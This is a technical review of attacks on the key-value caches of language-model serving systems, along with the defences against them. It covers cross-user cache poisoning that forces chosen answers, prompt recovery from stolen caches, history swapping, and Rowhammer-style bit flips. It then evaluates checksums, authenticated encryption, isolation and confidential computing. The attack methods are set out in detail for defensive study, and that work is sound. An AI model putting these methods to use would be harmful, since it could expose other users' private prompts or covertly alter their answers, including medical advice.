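An attacker can use the same effect to change answers. In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues published HijackKV, an attack that requires only ordinary requests to the service. The attacker submits their own text followed by a passage that other people are likely to use, such as a company's list of common questions. The engine stores the passage's state, which reflects the attacker's text, and reuses it when another user's request contains the same passage. The victim's prompt contains nothing malicious for a filter to detect.

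The attacker cannot read or edit the cache and does not need to see the victim's prompt, but must know that the service shares position-independent state between users. In the main experiments, the attacker also had their own copy of the model and used it to prepare the text.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make three open models of about 8 billion parameters give specific wrong answers to general and medical questions. The poisoned state made up 30 per cent of the victim's context. They report an average success rate of 94 per cent on a single attempt, but this matches the average in their results for *any* changed answer. The models gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. The lower figure better measures the attacker's control, because careless reuse damages answers even without an attacker. On one set of questions, such reuse alone cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from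 73 to 58 per cent.

The attacker prepared each text for one question but did not have to predict how the question would be worded. When the researchers paraphrased each question in five ways, the attack still succeeded 94 per cent of the time.

The attack succeeded less often when the attacker prepared the text on a different model from the target. Text prepared on Llama-3.1-8B changed about 75 per cent of the larger Llama-3.3-70B's answers, but produced the attacker's chosen answer only 37 per cent of the time. On two small models, it changed about 90 per cent of the answers and produced the chosen one about 13 per cent of the time. An attacker who does not know which model a service runs can therefore change its answers more easily than choose what they say.

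The effect also lasted into later parts of a conversation, even after the subject changed. With 1,024 tokens of unrelated text between the poisoned passage and the question, the model still gave the chosen answer 55 per cent of the time on average. With 2,048 tokens, it did so 47 per cent of the time.

### Limits of the HijackKV result

Nobody has shown this attack on a production service. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments offline on public or local models. Before publishing, they told the founders of a start-up that sells this kind of cache reuse about the attack.

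A service is exposed only if it shares position-independent state between users, and the attack also depends on timing. If the cache already holds an honest entry for the passage, the attacker's version may never be stored. The attack also fails if the engine discards the poisoned entry before anyone reuses it. The main experiments assume that the poisoned entry is already in the cache, so their success rates leave out the hardest step, which is getting it there. Popular passages are usually cached already, and obscure ones are seldom requested again. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider moderately shared material, such as internal documents and code files, the most exposed.

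The success rate also rises as the passage fills more of the victim's context. The chosen answer came out 67 per cent of the time on average when the passage filled a tenth of the context, and 98 per cent when it filled half.

For *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, a second group, at Aalto University in Finland, reran HijackKV with a limited computing budget, on different models and mostly on programming tasks. Its success rate ranged from 2 to 68 per cent and averaged 29 per cent, so the original 94 per cent is a poor guide to how well the attack would work in an arbitrary deployment. Even the lower average would be unacceptable in a service that strangers share.

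### Reusing state from earlier reasoning

The Aalto researchers focused mainly on systems that save the cached state of a model's earlier answers and retrieve it when a similar question arrives. The aim is to help the model do better by giving it a solved example in its context. These systems match questions by meaning, so the new question does not have to repeat any of the old text. They store state only for the final response and discard the reasoning before it, but that reasoning has already influenced the response's keys and values.

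In the study, published in October 2026, the attacker used only the chat interface and could choose which of their own conversations to save in a shared store. The table gives the range of attack success rates across three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each.

| Task | Exact query | Other queries in the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 46–79% | 20–24% |
| Short programming tasks | 40–71% | 37–46% |
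| Longer programming tasks | 61–77% | 16–28% |

In the programming tasks, the attack counted as successful only if the code ran and did what the attacker wanted, such as sorting a list in the wrong direction. These results are convincing, particularly the 37 to 46 per cent success rate on queries the attacker had not prepared for. The 20 to 24 per cent on science questions is much weaker evidence because each question had four options, so a model guessing at random would pick the attacker's option a quarter of the time. The models also sometimes picked that option without any poisoned state.

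The researchers built the store from poisoned samples and mention no unpoisoned entries. A real store would hold mostly unpoisoned entries, which would compete with the poisoned ones for the three places the system filled for each question. The researchers also tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

One study tested whether the discarded reasoning mattered by comparing the stored state with state computed from the same response on its own. The stored state had more effect with every model and task. A separate test on one model kept the response and question the same and changed only the answer named in the discarded text. The model's preference shifted towards the named answer in 83 of 96 cases, so the hidden state had carried specific information, not just noise.

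Inspecting the retained text was a weak safeguard. The researchers suggest inspecting everything that contributed to the state, including the prompt and the discarded reasoning, before the system saves that state. This requires more moderation and still depends on how well the filter recognises misleading reasoning. An operator could instead save the response as text and have the model process it again. This removes the hidden influence, but not any false statements in the response. A similar choice arises when agents pass cached state to one another.

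### Recomputing part of the passage

Most position-independent systems already recompute some of a reused passage to improve the answers. *CacheBlend* (2024) introduced a method that recomputes a small fraction of the tokens to account for the earlier text in the new request. An example on LMCache's *Blending* page, which documents an older mode, recomputes 15 per cent of the tokens.

This also replaces some of the poisoned state. Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the tokens. The hybrid method combines two existing rules, one that picks the opening tokens of each passage and one that picks the tokens whose state has changed most. The other method picks the tokens that receive the most attention from the user's question. Success means that the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, and costs are relative to the hybrid method at 20 per cent, which is set to 1.

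| Share recomputed | Hybrid: attack success | Hybrid: cost | Attention: attack success | Attention: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.0% | 1.00 | 49.5% | 1.15 |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.84 | 35.5% | 2.06 |
| 60% | 29.0% | 2.63 | 22.5% | 2.97 |
| 80% | 11.5% | 3.53 | 13.0% | 4.02 |

With the hybrid method, raising the share of tokens recomputed from 20 to 80 per cent cut attack success from 73.0 to 11.5 per cent but took 3.53 times as much computation. At the higher setting, reuse avoids recomputing only a fifth of the passage's tokens, and some attacks still succeed. With a little more computation, an operator could reprocess the whole passage and remove the old context completely.

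The choice of tokens matters most when only a small share is selected. At 20 per cent, selecting by attention uses 15 per cent more resources than the hybrid method and lowers attack success by 23.5 points. It also does better than the hybrid method does at 40 per cent, which uses far more resources. The advantage disappears by 80 per cent.

Rules that choose which tokens to recompute for the sake of accuracy can be poor at removing an attack. In another test, the engine recomputed half the passage. The attack succeeded 38 per cent of the time when the engine used CacheBlend's rule, 49 per cent when it recomputed the opening tokens, and 31 per cent when it chose tokens at random. An attacker can also prepare for recomputation, and doing so raised success by up to 19 per cent in these experiments. Deleting or compressing cache entries did less to stop the attack than recomputing them.

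Recomputing only a small share of the cache has another disadvantage in models that reason before answering. Xie and colleagues tested eight recomputation methods on four such models and three sets of questions, 12 combinations in all. When recomputing 20 per cent or less, the methods lost accuracy in 9 to 12 of the combinations and made the model write more in 10 or 11. The damaged cache seems to make models recheck what they have read. The word "Wait" was 1.7 to 6.4 times as likely to begin a new sentence or line of reasoning as it was with a correct cache.

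The extra writing can cancel the time saved. In one of three serving tests, two of the methods produced the first token several times faster than full processing but took about twice as long to finish. They finished sooner than full processing in the other two tests. An operator should therefore measure the time to a complete answer before accepting any security risk for speed.

### Encoding each passage on its own

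The operator can keep the old context out of a shared passage's state by having the engine process each passage in a separate request, either alone or after a fixed text the operator has chosen, and storing that version. The state then depends only on text the operator knows, so matching on the passage is safe again.

Ikeda and colleagues adopted this design after the surname experiment. They chose not to store a document's state during the first user's request, which would have saved time, because of the risk of leaks. Zhang and colleagues likewise consider HijackKV less applicable to systems that encode passages independently, although they did not test it on one.

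Every cache entry has to follow this design. In the LMCache example, the software stores three passages from a single ordinary prompt and then reuses them in a different order. The stored version of the second passage may therefore contain information from the first. This is harmless if the operator wrote the whole prompt, but not if a user supplied part of it. Software that corrects a passage for the current request should never save the corrected version for other users, because it reflects the current user's text. An operator can test this by submitting the same passage after two different texts and comparing what the engine stores. The two versions should be identical apart from small rounding differences.

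Encoding documents separately reduces quality when the answer depends on several of them, because each is encoded without the others as context. Ikeda and colleagues measured this effect on a scale from 0 to 1 with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Task | Full processing | Separate encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about one scientific paper | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Questions across documents (HotpotQA) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
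| Questions across documents (2WikiMultihopQA) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Questions across documents (MuSiQue) | 0.61 | 0.40 |

A service that answers questions about one manual at a time loses little, but one that compares contracts could lose a great deal.

Xie and colleagues recovered part of the loss. They found that most of the change earlier text makes to a passage is the same whatever that text says, so they encoded every passage behind one generic Wikipedia text of about 2,200 tokens and then dropped that text from the cache. Before any recomputation, this removed 42 to 58 per cent of the damage, measured as the drop in the likelihood of the model's normal output. They then recomputed 20 per cent of each passage and used the result to adjust the rest. On one graphics processor, the complete method's peak request rate was 1.6 to 2.5 times that of full processing. They studied speed and accuracy,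 not attacks, but encoding passages behind a fixed text has the property that security requires, provided that no user can choose the text.

Separate encoding does not prevent prompt injection, because the model still reads any malicious instruction in the document.

### Choosing a rule for reuse

Operators can also limit the damage by letting each tenant reuse only its own cache entries, which vLLM supports with salts. With position-independent reuse, they have to check where the salt is added. If each passage starts a new chain of lookup keys, as in UCM, a salt in the request's first block does not affect the keys of later passages, so the software has to add the salt to each passage's key.

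Separation also reduces reuse. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) presents a more selective scheme for vLLM that blocks a shared prefix only after suspicious reuse by several users. Compared with isolating every user, it achieved up to 70 per cent more cache reuse and up to 30 per cent lower latency. The scheme addresses timing leaks in exact-prefix caches, so these results indicate how much isolation reduces reuse and speed, but they are not evidence of protection against poisoned passages.

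The other control is to reject state that looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest recomputing part of a passage and refusing to reuse it if the result differs too much from the stored state. For the keys, a simple measure of the difference would be

$$D = \frac{\lVert K_{\text{stored}} - K_{\text{new}} \rVert}{\lVert K_{\text{new}} \rVert}$$

They did not test this policy, and choosing a threshold would be difficult because harmless text in front of a passage changes its keys by about 50 per cent. A threshold of 0.2 would reject most untampered entries, and one of 0.6 would accept any attack that stayed within the normal range. The check makes more sense when the operator encodes every passage separately and compares the stored state with a fresh copy made in the same way. An untampered entry should then differ only by rounding error, so the threshold can be very low.

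| Rule | Protection against another user's context | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-prefix reuse | Complete, if matching is correct and nobody alters the cache | Few cache hits when documents change order |
| Reuse within one tenant | Keeps out other tenants, but not colleagues or the user's own earlier conversations | Repeated computation and storage for each tenant |
| Separate encoding | Keeps user text out of shared entries | Lower accuracy across several documents |
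| Partial recomputation | Partial, even at 80 per cent | Loses most of the saving before it stops most attacks |
| Rejection on deviation | Unknown | No tested threshold |

Exact-prefix reuse is the sensible default for a service that strangers share. If it saves too little computation, the operator can encode a fixed collection of approved documents separately and keep all user-written text out of the shared passage store. Partial recomputation can then improve the answers, but the operator should not count it as a security control. An operator who switches a running system to separate encoding should empty the store first, because the old entries still reflect the context in which the engine computed them.

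## Protecting cached state in storage and in transit

Exact-prefix reuse keeps other users' text out of an answer only if nobody changes the stored keys and values. Few people can reach the cache while it stays in GPU memory. Large deployments often move it elsewhere, and each move gives more people and programs a chance to read or change it.

### Why the cache leaves the graphics processor

A graphics processor's memory is fast but small. When it fills up, the engine can delete older cache entries and recompute them later, or move them to main memory or disk. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) estimates that reading a 50-gigabyte cache takes 15 milliseconds from the processor's own memory and 800 milliseconds from main memory. Loading a cache is still usually faster than recomputing it. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable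 KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that one H100 processor loaded the cache of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from main memory 1.9 to 11.8 times as fast as it could recompute it.

Caches also move between machines. Some operators process prompts on one group of servers and generate replies on another, so every request's cache crosses the network. Others keep caches in a shared store so that any server can resume a conversation.

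According to *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025), services usually encrypt the connection to the user but almost always store and send the cache unencrypted, because they expect encryption to slow replies too much. The table lists who typically has access to an unprotected cache. A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one computer.

| Location | Who can read the cache | Who can change it |
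|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor | The serving engine and the host's administrators | The same |
| Main memory | The engine, the host's administrators and whoever controls the hypervisor | The same |
| Local disk | All of these, plus anyone with a backup or the drive itself | Any account that can write to the cache files |
| Shared store | Every server with read access, and the store's administrators | Every server with write access, and the store's administrators |
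| Network | Anyone who can capture the traffic | Anyone who can intercept and alter the traffic |

Read access to the cache alone can expose prompts. Luo and colleagues compared stolen cache entries with entries that their own copy of the model produced for candidate tokens. In the strongest version of this test, they recovered prompts almost word for word from two small Llama models.

### Replacing part of a conversation's history

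An attacker with write access to the cache can change a model's answers, as in the espresso experiment that Ganesh and colleagues published in November 2025. Their attack, History Swapping, assumes this access in storage or during a transfer.

The overall success rate, 64 of 324 configurations across four Qwen 3 models, understates the danger because all 64 topic changes came from runs that replaced the state in every layer. The study's settings imply 108 such runs, so full replacement worked 59 per cent of the time. Larger models were no more resistant, with the 32-billion-parameter model changing topic in 17 runs and the 4-billion-parameter model in 15.

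These results contradict the study's introduction, which says that overwriting later layers can "consistently redirect generation". Replacing the last quarter of the layers did have a smaller effect in one model, which wrote items 6 to 8 of a numbered list twice. A reviewer should rely on the results and not assume that only the later layers need protection.

The attacker's control was also imprecise. In one set of runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, Ganesh and colleagues varied only the share of the history they replaced. With a quarter replaced, the model kept writing about coffee for roughly 800 tokens before it turned to stars. With half replaced, it repeated fragments such as "1000" until it reached the length limit. With three quarters replaced, it changed topic at once. A monitor that checked only the first few hundred tokens after the tampering would have missed the delayed change.

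The experiments used only one pair of topics, in single-turn conversations with the models' reasoning mode off. They show that someone with write access can impose a new subject, but not how reliably they can change one account number or approval while leaving the rest of an answer intact, a change that would be harder for a user to notice.

### Damaged answers and chosen answers

An attacker who only wants to make a service unreliable needs much less precision. *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, October 2025) tested attacks that altered cached keys in selected layers by adding random noise, setting them to zero or rotating them. The main tests used two older models, GPT-2 Medium and Llama 2 7B.

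On SQuAD, a test in which the model finds answers in a passage, the score fell from 77.4 to 7.2 out of 100. Accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell by more than 23 per cent. These large losses are evidence that an attacker can sabotage the model, but not that they can control its output, because the attacker did not choose which wrong answers it gave.

Hossain and colleagues also derive a limit on the effect of small changes. If an attacker adds δ to a key *k*, the score that a query *q* gives that key changes by

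$$|q\cdot(k+\delta)-q\cdot k| = |q\cdot\delta| \le \lVert q\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

before the usual division by the square root of the vector length. A small error therefore has a limited direct effect on the score. This is little comfort when someone has write access, because they can make δ as large as they like.

Setting cached keys to zero made Llama 2 more confident in its predictions, so an operator who watches only for low confidence could miss this kind of damage.

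The study tested three lightweight defences: clearing part of the cache periodically, randomly hiding entries and smoothing sudden changes. Under attack, accuracy was 60 per cent with or without any of them. The attack was too mild to show whether they worked, and the researchers consider the defences insufficient on their own.

### Limiting access and encrypting the links

The easiest protection is to give fewer accounts access to the cache. Each serving engine should have its own account that can reach only the entries for its model and tenant group. Servers that only read from a common store don't need permission to write to it. Test systems should not share a store with live ones. People who maintain the hardware rarely need to open cache files.

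An operator can even block the serving engine from accessing caches it is not using. In *Here is a GIFT* (2026), a separate monitor moves unused state into protected main memory that the engine cannot reach. The engine can ask the monitor to move a block back. The monitor also records who owns each block and restores that record when the block returns. This design avoids the overhead of encrypting the moved cache, but the operator has to trust the monitor.

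Access limits do not stop someone who misuses legitimate access. If an attacker takes over a server that is allowed to write to the store, the store will accept whatever that server sends.

The operator needs network links that encrypt the data, detect changes and verify both machines. vLLM's cache transfers do none of this by default. *C8s* (2026) describes a system for clusters in which a machine must also prove what software it started with. Encrypted links protect the cache from someone who can only tap or alter the traffic, but not from a compromised machine at either end, which handles the cache unencrypted. They also do not protect a file after it arrives.

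### Authenticating each cache entry

The operator can protect a cached entry in storage and in transit by attaching a keyed authentication tag, like the one for reasoning that returns through the client. Yamamoto and Matsuura propose a plain hash to detect flipped bits, but this is weaker against an insider, because someone who can rewrite both the state and the hash stored beside it can make them match.

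A tag that covers only the numbers is not enough either, because the state swapped in for the espresso text was genuine output from the same model for a different text. The tag must also cover the text that the state belongs to.

VeilKV, which Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, propose, does this. In simplified form, it encrypts the state *s*<sub>n</sub> of each block and computes a tag:

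$$c_n = \mathrm{Enc}(s_n), \qquad t_n = \mathrm{MAC}_k(c_n,\, m_n,\, t_{n-1})$$

The description *m*<sub>n</sub> includes the model, the tokens in the prefix and the block's exact place in the cache. For private text it also includes the owner and a number that identifies the request. The previous block's tag, *t*<sub>n−1</sub>, links the blocks in order. Several users can share the state of a common system prompt, but nobody can attach one user's private continuation to another user's request without invalidating a tag. VeilKV checks the tag before it decrypts anything.

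VeilKV rejected all 493,640 attempts by Yi and colleagues to misuse protected entries, for example by changing the owner, altering the encrypted data or cutting off the end. In vLLM, two small models produced exactly the same output from restored caches as from unprotected ones.

These tests assume that the keys are safe. An attacker who controls the component that holds them can attach a valid tag to any state, and VeilKV will also protect state that a compromised engine has already altered. The system keeps a ledger of request numbers so that nobody can reuse an old entry, but an insider who can restore an earlier copy of the ledger might get around this. The prototype assumes that the storage prevents such a restoration, and it simulates the hardware that would guard the keys. A production version would need both protections.

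VeilKV is slow in its current form. With Llama-3.1-8B and prompts of 32 to 767 tokens, the median time to protect a cache ranged from 103 to 555 milliseconds, and recovery took 37 to 494 milliseconds. Users would notice a half-second delay before the first word, and recomputing the cache may be quicker for a prompt of a few hundred tokens.

### Why obfuscation is a poor substitute

Luo and colleagues propose KV-Cloak to avoid the delay of encrypting the cache. It multiplies each block of the cache by secret matrices and shuffles the rows, using a new random order for each block. In their test, this took 15.41 milliseconds per gigabyte, compared with 3,020.9 for standard AES encryption. Computing the cache from the prompt took 3,438.5, so AES encryption would have cancelled most of the benefit of keeping the cache.

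KV-Cloak's security argument relied on the number of possible orders of a block's rows, about 21 trillion for a block of 16 tokens. Yi and colleagues found that this number falls to 16 if the attacker submits a prompt that repeats a single token. The rows are then identical, so shuffling them has no effect, and the few remaining variations reveal the secrets. The attacker needs read access to the protected cache, a copy of the model, and the ability to send prompts that KV-Cloak protects with the same secrets it uses for the victim's prompts.

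In tests with 3,000 real prompts and 11 models, researchers attacking KV-Cloak recovered every token in the blocks they examined. They could not fully recover the order of the tokens, and placed only 29 per cent correctly in a smaller test. But the tokens alone were enough to pick the right password, card number or similar secret from 100 candidates 97.5 per cent of the time. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability on 17 November 2026.

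KV-Cloak also does not protect integrity, regardless of this attack. It has no authentication tag, so if someone alters a stored block, the server reverses the transformation and passes the damaged state to the model. Changing the secrets often would limit how many prompts one attack exposes, but the server still could not detect altered blocks.

The comparison with AES also made encryption look slower than it has to be, because Luo and colleagues timed a simple serial implementation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 13.9 gigabytes per second on a single core of a recent server processor with AES-GCM, a standard method that both encrypts and authenticates. That is about 72 milliseconds per gigabyte, roughly 40 times faster than the serial implementation.

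VeilKV's delay seems to have a similar cause. A 640-token cache for Llama-3.1-8B takes about 168 megabytes at the precision Yi and colleagues used, so the 555-millisecond delay works out to about 3.3 seconds per gigabyte. Part of that time is spent moving data between processors, which any encryption on the main processor requires. Still, the gap suggests that most of the delay comes from the prototype rather than the cryptography. An operator should test an optimised implementation of authenticated encryption before choosing anything weaker.

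### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses hardware to isolate a virtual machine so that the computer's owner cannot read or alter its memory. NVIDIA's recent hardware extends this protection to the graphics processor and encrypts data passing between it and the virtual machine. Before sending data, a customer can request attestation, a hardware-signed report that identifies the software loaded at launch.

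This is the only protection discussed here designed to keep a cloud provider's administrators away from a cache in use, though they can still switch the machine off. Asad and Grunseid describe the contents of the graphics processor's memory as encrypted, but Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that access controls protect them instead. The difference could matter to an operator worried about physical attacks on the hardware.

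The throughput lost in confidential mode depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid found that well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 per cent, while standard installations lost 30 to 40 per cent. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13 to 27 per cent. Serving engines normally copy data in the background while the graphics processor works. In confidential mode, the copies pass through an encrypted channel one at a time, and the engine has to wait for them. Both papers come from companies in the confidential-computing business, and most of Yin and Wang's results are from single runs, but both papers attribute the loss to moving data rather than to computation.

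Loading stored caches slows down the most. In Yin and Wang's test, the time to the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds when the engine had to restore a cache from main memory. Turning off the engine's background scheduling brought it down to 413 milliseconds. On another processor, storing only blocks that had appeared at least twice reduced the data moved out from 2.3 gigabytes to 2.3 megabytes and the wait from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

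Asad and Grunseid recommend keeping the cache entirely on the graphics processor in this mode. The hardware they tested also blocks direct transfers from the network to the graphics processor, which makes it harder to process prompts on one machine and generate replies on another. They did not measure how much this slows a system split that way.

These overheads give operators a reason to move the cache outside the protected area, and Luo and colleagues say that high-throughput services do so deliberately. The provider can then read or change the cache like any other file unless the software encrypts and authenticates it first.

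Attestation identifies the software that started, but that software may have flaws. An attacker who exploits a bug in the serving engine can read and change the cache from inside the protected area. Yin and Wang also found that customers on NVIDIA's B300 systems cannot verify the software that directs traffic between graphics processors, so they have to trust the host for it.

| Protection | What an insider or compromised server could still do | Measured overhead |
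|---|---|---|
| Limited access to the store | Misuse any account that has access, including the store administrator's | Not measured |
| Encrypted links | Read or change the cache at either end | 11–18% of bandwidth on links between graphics processors (Asad and Grunseid) |
| VeilKV | Create valid entries with stolen keys; protect state that was already wrong | 103–555 ms to protect and 37–494 ms to recover a short prompt |
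| KV-Cloak | Recover tokens with read access; alter state with write access | 15.41 ms per gigabyte |
| Confidential computing | Read or change everything from inside the protected software | 1–3% when well configured, 13–40% otherwise |

Most operators should begin by limiting access and encrypting links, which also protects against ordinary mistakes. Authenticated encryption is worth adding when caches stay on disk for hours or when several teams can write to the same store. Confidential computing makes sense when the operator does not trust the owner of the hardware. If agents exchange cached state, they also need to sign their messages, because encrypting the store does not show which agent sent an entry.

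### Catching accidental mix-ups

The engine can also give a request the wrong state by accident. Access limits don't prevent this, because the engine is allowed to use every block involved. *KVGUARD* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that looks for these errors in vLLM and SGLang.

In one vLLM bug, the engine had to restore two cache blocks from main memory but loaded only one. It marked both as ready, so the model read whatever the other block had held before. The address was valid and nothing crashed. Ordinary memory checkers miss errors like this because they treat the whole cache as a single area the program may use freely.

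KVGuard keeps a small record for each block, listing which requests may read or write it and which entries the engine has filled since it last assigned the block. It compares this record with what the engine does at each step, including transfers to main memory and other machines. When one machine sends a cache to another, the sender reports how many entries it wrote, so the receiver does not treat an incomplete delivery as complete.

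The tool detected all 29 past bugs that Cheong and colleagues collected from the two engines' histories, and raised no false alarms. It also found eight new violations, three in vLLM and five in SGLang. In one, SGLang released the cache of a cancelled request while another machine was still reading it. In another, several answers to the same request shared one transfer and overwrote one another's state. Some of the eight had no visible effect on current versions, but a later change to the engine could have made them produce wrong answers.

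KVGuard added 3.0 per cent to the time per output token for Qwen 2.5 14B on vLLM and 7.4 per cent on SGLang. Smaller models slowed down much more. Llama 3.2 1B took up to 3.7 times as long per token with ordinary prompts. With long prompts, it took 7.6 times as long on vLLM and 10.8 times as long on SGLang. The developers therefore intend KVGuard for testing new versions, investigating incidents, or running on a small sample of live servers, rather than for permanent use on every machine.

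An operator who moves caches between machines has good reason to run KVGuard before each upgrade, since many of the bugs involved such transfers or the scheduling around them. But KVGuard does not defend against tampering, because it checks who may use a block and whether the engine has filled it, not whether the numbers inside are right. A replaced cache file would pass if the engine loaded it in the normal way.

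## Detecting memory faults in shared cache blocks

KVGuard would also miss a single changed bit inside a block, which may change the answer to every request that shares the block.

### How a bit flips

Memory stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electric charge in a tiny cell. A bit flip is a change in a bit's value that no program made. It can happen by accident, for example when a cell loses its charge too soon.

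Attackers can use Rowhammer to flip bits in memory deliberately by reading the same rows repeatedly. Each read slightly disturbs the charge in neighboring rows. The hardware refreshes every row many times a second, but enough disturbance between two refreshes can flip a bit. According to *JENGA* (2026), a paper on Rowhammer countermeasures, researchers first disclosed the effect in 2014, and usually only some cells are vulnerable.

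The harm a bit flip does depends on which bit it hits. Serving engines commonly store the cache in BF16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign *s*, eight for the exponent *E* and seven for the fraction *M*.

$$\text{value} = (-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{M}{128}\right)$$

The number 0.5 has *s* = 0, *E* = 126 and *M* = 0. Flipping the lowest bit raises *M* to 1 and gives 0.5 × (1 + 1/128), or about 0.504. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to *E* and gives 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The first change is under 1 per cent and can pass unnoticed, but the second produces a number far larger than the other values in the calculation and breaks the output. If the stored number is between 1 and 2, flipping the same exponent bit gives infinity or "not a number", an error value that spreads through the later layers.

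### One flip, many requests

vLLM keeps a shared prefix block as one physical copy, so a single flip reaches every request that reads it. Yamamoto and Matsuura measured the consequences in April 2026. They gave Qwen3-8B a system prompt of about 103 tokens, ran 2 to 32 requests at once, and flipped one bit of a randomly chosen cached value in each of 2,400 trials. The model always picked its most likely token, and 60 trials without a flip reproduced the original answers exactly, so any difference came from the flip.

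The table shows five of the 16 bit positions, with 150 trials each. The second column uses 0.5 to illustrate each flip, but the real cached values varied.

| Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes | Requests with a changed answer | Trials that ended in gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 | 19.8% | 0 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 42.7% | 0 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 45.0% | 0 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | 45.9% | 0 |
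| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 91.9% | 127 |

At 13 of the 16 positions, the flips produced coherent but altered text. Only one of the 1,950 trials at those positions ended in gibberish. One altered answer gave "Oxygen" instead of "Helium" as an example name for labeling an atom. A filter that looks for repetition or nonsense would miss text like this.

An altered answer may be no worse than the original. Yamamoto and Matsuura compared the wording of the two but did not score whether the answers became wrong. Many services also pick words partly at random, so their answers vary without any fault. The trials show that a flip can change answers without an obvious sign, but not that an attacker can choose the new answer.

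In 120 further trials, the damage did not change the answers to requests with a different prefix. Damage to a model's weights would affect every user, so a routine test question might reveal it. Such a test can miss a damaged prefix block unless it uses the same system prompt as customers' requests.

Yamamoto and Matsuura sent 100 consecutive requests through each of 240 damaged caches, using two models. The share of changed answers showed no downward trend, and the engine never discarded the damaged block. A flipped sign bit changed about half of Qwen3-8B's answers. If that rate continued for 10,000 requests, one flip would alter about 5,000 answers.

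Yamamoto and Matsuura made all these flips in software, not with a physical attack on a chosen block. They offered a patch to vLLM's maintainers, who declined it because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

### Checking a block before reuse

The patch adds a checksum to each block. When the model finishes computing a block, the engine copies the block's keys and values from every layer to the main processor, computes their SHA-256 hash and stores it with the block's other records. Each time a new request matches the block, the engine computes the hash again. If the two hashes differ, the engine discards the block and recomputes it from the prompt.

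The check caught all 120 flips that Yamamoto and Matsuura injected, and it raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without a flip. Generation ran at 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, but this difference is noise, and the overhead was too small to measure.

That result probably doesn't apply to a busy server. The test ran one request at a time on a workstation whose main and graphics processors share memory. On most servers, the engine would first have to copy each block across a slower connection. Each block of Qwen3-8B's cache takes 2.25 mebibytes, so the six full blocks in the test took 13.5 mebibytes. A 2,000-token system prompt fills 125 blocks, or about 281 mebibytes, and this design would copy and hash all of them for every request. Computing the hash on the graphics processor would avoid the copying, but Yamamoto and Matsuura only suggest this.

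The check also leaves gaps:

- A bit may flip after the engine has checked the block but before the model reads it. The model reads the block again for every token it writes, so a flip halfway through a long answer can affect the rest of that answer.
- The engine computes the first hash slightly after it makes the block available. A request that arrives in between gets an unchecked block, and if the bit flips in that interval, the hash will match the damaged numbers from then on.

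In the first case, the next request that matches the block triggers a new check, which limits the damage to requests already running. Without a checksum, an operator can recompute shared blocks at regular intervals, which limits the damage less precisely. A plain checksum is meant to catch stray bit flips, not tampering by an insider who can rewrite the checksum.

### Choosing the bit

A carefully chosen bit flip can give an attacker a great deal of control in a narrow task, though a random flip gives little. In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) tested five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters that they had trained to sort text into two to six categories. The attacker had to know which model the victim used, have a copy of it, and be able to flip a bit in the victim's cache while the model was running, but did not need the victim's data.

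One flip made the models give the attacker's chosen category 100 per cent of the time for most combinations of model and category, and at least 93.8 per cent of the time for the rest. With no flip, accuracy was unchanged, because the attack does not change the weights. A classifier that approves payments or screens messages would be an obvious target. The study did not test free-form answers, where forcing a specific sentence should be much harder than forcing one of six labels.

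Al Nahian and colleagues simulated these flips in software too. Separately, they reproduced an earlier Rowhammer experiment on an NVIDIA A6000 and got one repeatable flip. That flip was in test data, not in the cache of a running model, although Yamamoto and Matsuura cite it as confirmation that Rowhammer can flip bits in cached values.

The CacheTrap paper tests no defence. The checksum above would probably miss the attack, because the engine verifies shared blocks when a request first matches them, and CacheTrap changes the request's newly computed state after that. Memory that corrects single-bit errors would stop the attack.

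### Reading the wrong block

BlockJack, published in November 2026, changes the block table instead of the cached numbers. Suppose a patient's symptoms are in block 7 and an attacker's text is in block 12. If a fault changes the patient's table entry from 7 to 12, the model answers the patient using the attacker's text.

A checksum of a block's contents would not catch this fault. Block 12 holds exactly what the engine stored there, so its hash matches. Block 7 is also intact, and the engine may have checked it just before the fault.

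The researchers first changed table entries in software. In all seven small models they tested, changing one entry was enough to reveal another user's medical details. They then ran 248 scenarios based on real patient messages, in which the attacker described a milder form of the same complaint. In one scenario, a man with crushing chest pain and a numb arm was no longer told to seek help immediately. Five other language models rated the answers. Depending on the model tested and the model rating it, between 5.2 and 41.1 per cent of answers recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the question. The ratings often differed, and for Llama-3.2-1B they ranged from 5.2 to 31.9 per cent.

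*BlockJack* also includes a physical Rowhammer test. The attack exposed another user's text in 3 of 10 runs and altered another user's answer in 8 of 10, with each run lasting up to 90 minutes. The attacker needed to run a program on the same machine but had no access to the engine's memory.

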